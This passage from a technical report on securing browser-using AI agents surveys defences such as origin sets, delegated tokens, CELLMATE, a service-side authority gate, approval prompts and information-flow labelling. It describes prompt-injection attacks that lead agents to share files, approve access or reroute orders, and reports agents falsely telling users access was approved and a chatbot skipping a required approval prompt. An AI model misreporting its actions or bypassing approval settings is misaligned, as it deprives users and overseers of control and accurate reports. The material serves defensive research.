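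Vendors and companies can also block categories of site, such as banks. A blocklist is easy to enforce, but it tends to cover the obviously sensitive sites. The attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products mostly did damage through Gmail, WhatsApp, Amazon and Reddit. Blocking email would have stopped several of those attacks, but handling email is one of the main reasons people use an agent.

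Read-only access would let the agent open the contract but not share, edit or delete it. The service can enforce this through the scope of a delegated token, but if the agent uses a session cookie, another component has to identify which requests change data. Read-only access to the drive doesn't prevent a leak if the agent can write somewhere else, because it can read the contract and then type it into a stranger's form.

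### Chrome's sets of permitted origins

Google's design for Chrome limits both what the agent can read and where it can act. The agent, Auto Browse, launched in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins that the browser keeps for each session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it can also click and type.

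Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a cart at an online grocer. The recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable. The user's webmail would be in neither set, so an attacker who planted instructions in a comment under the recipe couldn't simply send the agent to the inbox.

When the model tries to visit a new origin, a separate function checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This function is a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic, a second model that receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly through a page. The same critic checks pages that redirect the agent to another origin. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public address, because an invented one could carry private data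 to an attacker's server.

The browser would remove frames from unlisted origins before sending the page to the model. This would prevent the attack in which an advertisement inside a webmail page contains instructions for the agent to copy the user's messages into the advertisement.

It isn't clear how much of this Chrome now enforces. Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins. In an August statement in *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google says that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't mention a separate read-only set.

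Even the full design has two weaknesses. It relies on a model to judge relevance, and an attacker may be able to make an unnecessary site look like part of the task. It also has only two levels of access, which Meng and colleagues call coarse. If an agent has write access to a mailbox to answer one message, the origin sets would not stop it from deleting the rest.

Berschadski adds that, in companies, an agent can't reach data its user isn't authorised to see. This limit is useful but isn't least privilege, because the agent in our example can still open the contract, as the manager can. Chrome's history labels pages the agent opened in the background as agent actions, which gives an investigator some of the evidence that endpoint software lacks.

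### Giving the agent its own credential

A service can set narrower limits if the agent has its own credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), prepared for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, contrasts delegation with impersonation. An agent that uses someone's session impersonates them, because the service can't easily tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the service issues a token that names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it.

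Suppose the manager asks an agent to summarise the supply contract. The drive could issue a token that names the manager and the agent, permits reading one folder, and expires after fifteen minutes, whereas a session cookie has none of these limits. If a planted comment then leads the agent to try to share the contract, the drive blocks the request because the token doesn't cover sharing.

| | The user's session cookie | A token issued to the agent |
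|---|---|---|
| Identifies | The user | The user and the agent |
| Permits | Whatever the user can do on the site | Only the actions in its scope |
| Lasts | As long as the user stays signed in | Minutes or hours, if the service keeps it short |
| To withdraw it | End the session, which also signs the user out | Revoke the token and leave the user signed in |
| The service's log can show | An action by the user | An action by the agent on the user's behalf |

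A cookie can have a short life too, as device-bound sessions show, but the browser renews it automatically for whoever is using the browser.

Engineers from companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI have drafted rules for such credentials. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that every agent needs a unique identifier and a credential with an explicit expiry time. They reject static API keys, long strings that programs present like a password, because they don't identify the agent and tend to stay valid for a long time. They also require that the model itself never have access to credentials. As with the password form in ChatGPT's cloud browser, this prevents credentials from being stolen but not from being misused.

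These rules are not yet a standard. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with a new version by September 2026. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) had earlier proposed *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, in which the program that requests access also names the specific agent that will use it, but that draft expired in February 2026. In July 2026, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) proposed combining several OAuth extensions, including one for evidence that the user consented.

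Delegation becomes harder when one agent passes part of its work to another. The manager's agent might send the contract to a translation agent, which needs to read only that file. South describes two ways to narrow the translation agent's permissions. The manager's agent can ask the authorization server for a token with fewer permissions, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or it can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets anyone holding a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer.

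Adding restrictions offline can make access harder to revoke. If the manager cancels the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to cancel the narrower tokens that other agents already hold. South suggests limiting the number of operations a token permits as well as how long it lasts. A token that permits one download allows at most one unwanted download, even if the cancellation arrives late.

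Token limits do little to restrict an agent that clicks through websites. Tokens govern requests to a service's API, the interface it offers to other programs, and South says that browser agents bypass those controls entirely. A read-only token for the drive therefore offers little protection if the agent can also open the drive in the manager's browser. South's paper mostly excludes agents that operate a computer directly.

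### Why rules about clicks fail

Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE, a system that narrows an agent's permissions in a logged-in browser. The system leaves the user's session unchanged but checks what the agent does with it.

Checking individual actions, such as clicking and typing, is a poor way to limit an agent's permissions, because the same click can do different things on different pages. Limiting clicks to certain positions on the screen doesn't help, because buttons can move when the screen size changes. An attacker may also be able to change the page after a program has checked a click but before the browser carries it out.

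Blocking a particular command doesn't work either. In a preliminary test, Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, the site from which an earlier attack had taken a user's private email address. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

CELLMATE therefore checks the HTTP requests that the agent's actions cause the browser to send. These requests have a more stable meaning than the actions themselves. On the code-hosting service GitLab, one kind of request adds an SSH key, which gives whoever holds the matching private key access to the user's code. The request has the same effect whether the agent clicked a button, pressed Enter or arrived through a search engine.

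### How CELLMATE turns a task into permissions

A program that intercepts a request needs to know what it does. Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the security-relevant requests and gives each one a name. Amazon's might contain these entries:

| Request | Name of the action |
|---|---|
| Fetch the cart page | ViewCart |
| Submit a change to the cart | UpdateCart |
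| Submit the final order | PlaceOrder |

The website's developers, a company's administrators or a trusted outside group then write policies for these actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition. This resembles a phone's permission system, in which someone defines the permissions before any app requests one.

When the user describes a task, CELLMATE uses a language model to predict which sites the task needs. The model then receives the task and each site's list of policies, picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish, and fills in any values, such as a price limit. The user can check and change the chosen policies and values before the agent starts.

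The model that makes these choices is never given web pages, so text planted in one can't cause it to add a permission. Once the user confirms the policies, only the user can change them. If the manager asks for a price comparison at one supplier, the agent can't open the drive, because the manager didn't mention it.

This also means CELLMATE users have to phrase their requests more precisely. If a user asks the agent to "purchase a coffee maker" without naming a shop, the agent gets no permissions.

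### A spending cap, worked through

Suppose a user asks the agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. CELLMATE selects one policy that allows ViewCart and another that allows PlaceOrder under a condition:

allow PlaceOrder if total ≤ $50

If the cart comes to $48, the order goes through. If planted text has led the agent to add a $200 tablet, CELLMATE blocks the order. (The rule would also allow a total of exactly $50, although the user said "under".)

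The total isn't in the request that places the order, so CELLMATE has to read it from the checkout page and keep a copy of the latest total, because the page has closed by the time the order goes out. That copy can briefly be out of date. If the agent changes the quantity of a $20 item from one to three and immediately checks out, CELLMATE might compare $20 with the cap when the real total is $60. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing down rapid actions, but a complete solution needs help from the site. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button until the new total appears.

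The $50 cap applies to each order, so the agent could also get around it by checking out two carts of $49 each and spending $98. CELLMATE can prevent this by counting orders. With a cap of c dollars per order and a limit of n orders, the agent can spend at most n × c dollars, so a limit of one order keeps the total within $50.

A price cap doesn't control what the agent buys or where the parcel goes. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the agent added the attacker's delivery address and then asked Amazon's assistant, Rufus, to place the order. CELLMATE could stop the agent from adding the address if the sitemap listed that action and the task didn't require it. The order would be harder to block, because a chat message to Rufus might never produce the PlaceOrder request in the agent's browser. Where a sitemap is incomplete, CELLMATE adds no protection to what the browser already had.

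### How well CELLMATE worked

Meng and colleagues tested how accurately three models chose policies for 209 tasks from shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Each model picked exactly the right set of policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. GPT-5.1 had the lowest score, with 34 of 36 travel tasks correct.

Choosing the right values was harder. The more relevant measure for a spending cap is accuracy on the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value, such as a price limit or quantity. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the policies and the values right in 81.25% of these tasks, GPT-5.1 in 84.38% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 96.88%.

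Some errors gave the agent unnecessary permissions, and others withheld permissions it needed. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart, apparently because the task mentioned a price limit. In another, the policy let the agent create a list but not rename it, so the agent couldn't have finished the task. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to include realistic limits and name the site clearly. Everyday requests are probably vaguer, which would make the user's check of the proposed policies more important.

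To test enforcement, the researchers wrote a map of 51 GitLab project functions and gave CELLMATE two harmless tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. They then replaced the agent with scripts that attempted 12 attacks directly, to simulate an attacker with complete control. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, which included attempts to steal access tokens, delete projects and add the attacker as a collaborator.

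This is strong evidence that the check works even if the model fails completely. It doesn't show how much an attacker could do with the permissions a task needs, because all 12 attacks used actions that the two tasks didn't call for. The researchers left out the same benchmark's Reddit attacks, which mostly tried to make the agent post phishing or abusive comments. Commenting was allowed there, and only the content was harmful.

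CELLMATE also doesn't detect whether hostile text shaped a permitted request. Detecting this requires a record of where the text came from, which label-based defences keep.

A test with 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE. With CELLMATE, it took 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) when the site's map had 100 entries and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) when it had 300. Users would hardly notice the delay, since an agent usually spends far more time waiting for its model.

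Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because websites or trusted third parties have to write the maps and keep them up to date. CELLMATE also doesn't yet check WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and that many sites use for live updates. An online document editor that saves changes this way would need a different check.

### What Hossen tested

CELLMATE's policies mostly concern kinds of action, but the details of a particular action sometimes matter more. A user who wants to give one accounting program access to their account hasn't agreed to let in every program that requests access. Hossen's study tests this distinction with two authorization-bearing actions, which change who has access to the user's resources.

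The consent scenario is the billing-export attack described earlier, in which the user asks only for a summary. In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the account's billing events to an outside address. The user delegated some setup work but never chose where the billing data would go.

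Hossen compared these attacks with three controls. The authorised control tested whether the agent could still do what the user wanted, the near-miss control changed one detail, and the benign control used the attack's task with a harmless page. The table shows the main results with and without a check at the service.

| Condition | What the user's task named | What the page asked for | Completed without the check | Completed with the check |
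|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No access request or webhook address | The attacker's | 73 of 73 | 0 of 70 |
| Authorised control | The exact access or address | The same access, or nothing | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |
| Near miss | Access to Billing Workspace Archive | Access to Billing Workspace | Not tested | 0 of 13 |
| Benign control | No access request or webhook address | Nothing | 0 of 19 | 0 of 73 |

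The planted note led the agents to approve access and register addresses, which they didn't do in the benign control. In the webhook version of that control, they could still open the settings page from the guide, but none did anything there.

### Telling the model the rule

A developer might try to prevent these attacks with an instruction to the model. Hossen tested one saying that only the user's task could authorise access and that text on web pages was untrusted. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the attacker's request in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction. With so few runs, that drop could easily be chance. The instruction also once stopped the agent from approving access that the user had asked for.

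The same instruction appeared to work much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. The code of those pages marked the planted note as untrusted, and the pages used the words "OAuth consent", which closely matched the instruction. The difference between 1 and 7 is unlikely to be chance alone (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test), but the versions differed in several ways and the test can't show which difference mattered. A real attacker wouldn't label the text as untrusted, so tests on labelled pages can make a defence look better than it is.

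### The check at the service

Hossen's alternative is the authority envelope gate, a check that runs on the service. The envelope, E, is the set of grants or addresses that the user's task authorises, and the service receives it before the agent opens any page. For an access grant, each item in the set has three parts:

(client, account, scope)

A service can keep a list of the access it allows. Each item on the list names a client, which is the program asking for access, and a scope, which is what that program may do. For a webhook, the item is just the address. The service completes a request only if it matches an item on the list.

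A task that asks for a summary authorises no grants, so the envelope, E, is empty and the service refuses every grant. In the near-miss case, E contains access to Billing Workspace Archive. A request for Billing Workspace has the right client but the wrong account, so it isn't in E. If E had specified only the client, the service would have granted the request.

The planted note still deceived the agents. They sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs with the gate, often more than once, and the service rejected all 103 requests.

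The gate stopped all 70 attacks partly because of how the test was designed. Each attack task had an empty envelope, and the test offered no other way to complete the action, so no request could have succeeded. Two other results are more informative. The agents were still deceived in every run, so the models' caution doesn't explain the gate's score. A gate that refused everything would also have stopped every attack, but this one didn't block any of the 73 authorised runs.

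The agent's report to the user can still be misleading. In two consent runs, the agent wrote in its final answer that access had been approved, although the service had refused it. Hossen recommends that products show the service's decision directly to the user.

### What a real service would need

The gate's main drawback is that the user has to be specific. A request to complete the setup tasks in a guide doesn't include a webhook address, so its envelope is empty and the service would reject an honest company's address as well as an attacker's. The user would have to repeat the request with the address in it. Hossen didn't measure how often this would happen, because every webhook address in the test guides was the attacker's.

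Something also has to translate the user's request into an envelope of permissions. In some of Hossen's tests, a simple program did this, but it recognised only two fixed forms of task and granted no permissions for anything else. In others, the permissions were already written out next to the task. Neither method would handle a request like "let the new billing tool into our workspace". CELLMATE's difficulty with price limits and quantities suggests that a language model would sometimes get such details wrong too, and the service would then block something the user wanted or allow something they didn't.

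The test gate also took the scope from the pending request without comparing it with the task. On a real service, the program requesting access chooses the scope, so a program the user had agreed to let read invoices could also request permission to change them. A real envelope would therefore have to name the scope.

Hossen ran all the tests on a synthetic service with no login step. The main tests used two models, one agent framework and one planted note per scenario, with 5 to 10 runs for each combination. These limits matter most for the 73 of 73 result, since other notes and models gave lower rates. They matter less for the gate, which compares values in ordinary code whatever the model. But the gate protects only the requests it checks, and an attacker could look for another page on the service with the same effect.

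The service must also recognise that an agent is acting and receive what the task permits (the envelope) through a channel that web pages can't influence. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agent and the service, so it could arrange this now. A public cloud drive would need the agent's vendor to send the envelope. For webhooks, the user's browser could compare the request with the envelope instead of the service, because the request contains the whole address. Only the service can check an approval click, because the click doesn't identify the program asking for access. The delegated tokens in the draft standards could carry the envelope, but the service would still have to compare each request with it.

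## When does asking the user to approve an action help?

Asking the user helps most when prompts are rare and name exactly what the agent is about to do. The user usually knows whether they wanted a file shared, and the browser and the website can't reliably tell. But people soon stop reading frequent prompts. In a coding test, 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

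### Forms of approval in current products

| Form | What the user decides | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | Whether the agent may take one step | ChatGPT's cloud browser, for bookings and payments; Claude in Chrome, on some sites |
| Per site | Whether the agent may use a website | ChatGPT's cloud browser and desktop app; Claude in Chrome |
| Per plan | Whether the agent may carry out a proposed approach on named sites | Claude in Chrome, in manual mode |
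| Watching | Whether to stop the agent while it works on a sensitive page | ChatGPT agent and Atlas, both now retired |
| Handing back control | Nothing, because the user does that step | ChatGPT's cloud browser, for passwords; Edge for Business, for logins and payments |
| Automatic approval | Nothing, unless a model reviewing the action objects | Claude in Chrome and Claude Code; Codex, if the user turns it on |

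By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before using each website. MacStories reports that users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking their relevance and risk, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. Even on allowed sites, OpenAI requires separate confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment.

In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, the user approves a plan that lists the sites Claude will use and what it will do there. Claude then works within the plan but asks again before steps such as downloading a file. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three actions that need explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. Sending a message isn't one of them. The guide also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode in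 which Claude doesn't pause to ask, which is hard to reconcile with requiring permission for those three actions in every mode.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. When the user took over the browser to type a password, the agent stopped taking screenshots. Claude in Chrome can have 1Password fill in the login, so the user doesn't need to take over.

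### What the prompt has to show

Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to collect suppliers' prices and save them in a spreadsheet on the cloud drive. A planted comment leads the agent to share the supply contract with a competitor. Just before the agent clicks "Share", the manager sees this prompt:

*Allow the agent to submit a form on your drive?*

The manager is expecting the agent to save a spreadsheet there, so the request looks reasonable and the manager approves it. The product could have described the same click differently:

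*Share "Supply contract" with an address outside your company, sales@competitor.example?*

The manager never asked for that and now has an obvious reason to refuse.

The harness should take the file name and recipient from the request itself, not from the agent's description of it. It should also check that the request hasn't changed between the approval and the click.

Sometimes even showing the user an action's exact details isn't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks the user to approve sending it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see the problem unless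 the prompt also shows what the file was made from.

In a test of four kinds of prompt, 80 volunteers, 20 per kind, each made 12 decisions. Half of the decisions were about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
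| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, since the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half the requests they saw were unsafe. In ordinary use, attacks are much rarer and people have less reason to be suspicious.

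The better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take about 55 minutes, so this much detail is practical for only a few actions.

### Making sure the user answers

Asking the user to approve an action helps only if the agent can't give the approval itself. Agents in Hossen's tests pressed a service's own consent button, so the prompt has to appear somewhere the agent can't click, such as a separate panel of the browser. If the agent operates the whole desktop, it may be able to reach that panel too, and a prompt on the user's phone would be safer. Other software must not be able to answer the prompt either. In the ClaudeBleed attack, a malicious extension answered in the user's place.

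A product may also skip an approval prompt that the user has turned on. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five OpenAI and Anthropic products in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but no setting would have guaranteed a prompt while keeping the tool available.

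### How quickly people stop reading

Older research on browser warnings and consent dialogs found that people tend to accept prompts that look familiar, and that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works. Evidence from AI agents suggests the same, though most of it comes from programming.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. An experiment by the company gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

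The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose who saw the dangerous command early or late, so some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing these prompts with automatic approval.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% became less likely. The study's analysis of reviewers' comments favours habituation over improvement in the agents as the explanation for increased approval.

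Prompts that are hard to understand add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the user's files. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking more often can make an agent less safe, because each prompt uses up some of the user's attention. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose one product asks about every action, and its tired user refuses 5% of the dangerous ones. Another asks less often and misses half of the dangerous actions, but its more alert user refuses 17% of the ones it does ask about. The second product stops 8.5% of the dangerous actions, compared with 5% for the first, though that is still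 very few.

Watching the agent doesn't solve the problem of attention either. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others. Overseeing the agent helped them avoid manipulative pages, but it narrowed their attention and took a lot of mental effort. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, so someone who had stopped paying attention would have approved everything. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) compares watch mode to Tesla's requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which doesn't ensure that they watch the road.

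### Predicting what the user would allow

A program that learns a user's preferences could answer some approval prompts for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

The study included 203 people in the United States, after two others were removed for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the tool didn't need.

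Participants' choices depended heavily on the subject of the request. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. Even within travel, they chose it 43.9% of the time for a calendar but 17.8% for a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. Older participants gave fewer standing permissions, while people who were more familiar with AI shared more. Seeing the assistant request unnecessary data made some participants more cautious.

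Even so, 97.0% of participants shared more data than the task required at least once. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that a tool needed it, and 37.6% of the time when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary.

The prediction model combined each person's background and past decisions with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but the test included only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out every case where the participant wanted to be asked again. Of the tested answers, 69% were "always share", so a program that shared everything would have scored 69%. Without any past decisions to learn from, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than sharing everything. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its score to 77.7%.

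The model would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants said never to share, and withheld 14.8% of the data they said always to share. When it answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of the decisions, leaving the user to make the rest.

Wu and colleagues trained their model to reproduce people's choices, including their over-sharing, so a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily be safer. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A model trained on those clicks could reproduce approvals that came from fatigue rather than preference. Wu and colleagues also studied only data sharing, so we can't infer from their accuracy figures how well a model would predict decisions about deleting files or making payments.

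### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that reviews each action. In Claude Code, the reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if Claude can't make progress.

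Claude Code began using this mode by default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. It is already the default in the Chrome extension's newer side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

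Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic approval on. But the latest Claude models averaged a 0.09% attack success rate even without the reviewer, so the test shows little about how much the reviewer helped. Automatic review had a clearer benefit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so neither reviewer was tested against an attacker who adapted to it.

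Michael and Roesner object that users often have to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can't inspect or control. Codex at least makes automatic review a visible setting, but turning it on applies it to every tool in the session.

### Last safeguard or transfer of responsibility?

Asking for approval helps most when an action can't be undone and only the user knows whether it is wanted. In the earlier email example, a second model with only the agent's information couldn't recognise the forged approval either, but the manager could in seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms already share the principle that an agent should pause before a consequential action and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. Despite its results for automatic approval, Anthropic recommends that people personally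 review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Critics see approval prompts as a way to hold tired users responsible for a product's weakness. When Atlas launched, Willison wrote that its main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf. Users can reasonably accept responsibility for agreeing to send a contract to a named competitor, but hardly for approving "submit form" when it is the sixtieth prompt of the day.

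Employers can check whether reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Neither measure is much use to a person running an agent in their own email account.

Products can prompt users less often by letting the agent take reversible actions without asking and giving the user a way to undo them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone. An agent could rename a file on the drive on its own, because the manager can change the name back. Sharing the contract should still require approval, because withdrawing access won't recover a copy that the competitor has already downloaded.

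## Can tracking where information came from stop a deceived agent?

Tracking where information came from can stop a deceived agent from doing harm, because ordinary software can refuse an action that a stranger's text may have influenced, without relying on the model's judgment. In tests published in October 2026, one such system blocked every attack, even though the attacker could usually choose the model's output. But the software needs information about which text came from strangers, and websites don't yet provide it.

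### Two labels for every piece of data

This approach is called information-flow control. Each piece of data carries a label, and the software around the model enforces rules based on the labels.

An integrity label records whether a piece of data may influence a consequential action, such as a payment. The user's request is trusted, and so is text that a site's operator vouches for. Text that a stranger could have written is untrusted. An honest product review gets the same untrusted label as a malicious one, so the software never has to detect attacks.

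A confidentiality label lists who may receive the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter version of each label:

integrity = trusted, only if both pieces are trusted

readers = R₁ ∩ R₂

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent summarises the supply contract together with a comment from a supplier's page. The contract is trusted and may go only to the manager and the cloud drive, while the comment is untrusted and may go to anyone. The summary is therefore untrusted and may go only to the manager and the drive.

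Applying these rules to everything a model reads would soon stop the agent from working. A single comment would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the software would then refuse every consequential action. Most of the research described below tries to avoid this.

### A model that plans and a model that reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools. Untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing their contents.

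Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The privileged model plans to find the meeting notes, get the document's name and Bob's address from them, and send the document. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to this plan, but it could lead the quarantined model to return the wrong document name or the attacker's address, which the assistant would then use to carry out the plan.

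CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses that flaw, as Willison acknowledged. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. In the example, a policy could stop the document from going to an address that isn't among its permitted readers. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on the AgentDojo tests, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

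FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the planning model choose its next step as it goes. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing the result would make the label on the model's context stricter. Other results stay visible, which gives the model more information. The model can also inspect a variable, but the software then updates the context's label and applies the stricter rules.

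### Why web pages are harder to label

CaMeL and FIDES assume that each tool has a known effect. An email tool takes a recipient and a message, so a policy can check both. But a click takes only a target, and the click's effect depends on the page.

Systems that track where information came from also assume that tools return data with usable labels. An email's headers show its sender and recipients. A web page comes with little more than its origin, although it may mix the site operator's text, strangers' comments and the user's private details.

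One defense is to hide the page from the planning model completely, which is secure but forces the model to guess what is on the screen. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested a version of CaMeL that works this way in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model, it completed 9.1% of one set of ordinary web tasks, compared with 90.9% for an undefended agent.

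Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) hides only the regions of a page that the site's owner has marked as containing other people's content (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*). The planning model sees a placeholder for each region and can query a quarantined model about it. The answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't carry an instruction such as "go to this address".

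In a test on GitLab with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, 17% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with UCM. But a short answer from the quarantined model can still be false. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one matches. If text in the attacker's project name produces a false "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding policies on particular actions or asking the user to confirm them.

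### How SPIDES checks an action

Zverev and colleagues designed SPIDES to close this gap and to protect private data, which UCM does not. (Zverev and Kristina Nikolić were the joint lead authors of the UCM paper.)

The user first lists the sites whose operators they trust. Those operators add integrity and reader labels to the elements of their pages. An element without its own label inherits one from the element that contains it, so an operator can label a whole comment section at once. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public, whatever labels those sites provide.

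The harness also keeps a label for the model's context, which starts as trusted and public. When a page arrives, the harness substitutes a variable for any text that would make this label stricter. To use the hidden text, the model can either send it to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable, or reveal the text to itself. Revealing untrusted text makes the context untrusted, and revealing private text shortens the context's list of permitted readers. The label never becomes less strict during the task.

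Before each action, the harness combines the context's label with the labels of any variables the action uses. The table shows what the harness requires to allow each action without asking the user.

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the page | None |
| Filling in a form without submitting it | No untrusted influence, or the site may receive the data |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a site the user has listed as trusted | No untrusted influence |
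| Clicking, navigating or submitting on any other site | No untrusted influence, or the site may receive the data |
| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

SPIDES applies a stricter rule to clicks on trusted sites because it assumes the user has accounts only on those sites. It can't reliably detect whether the user is signed in to a particular site, so it treats every click on a trusted site as one that could use the user's account.

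### A purchase with a trusted price and an untrusted review

In an example based on one from Zverev and colleagues, a shop page for earbuds shows a price, the latest review and the user's saved card. An attacker wrote the review to steer any agent that reads it.

| On the page | Integrity | Who may receive it | What the model first sees |
|---|---|---|---|
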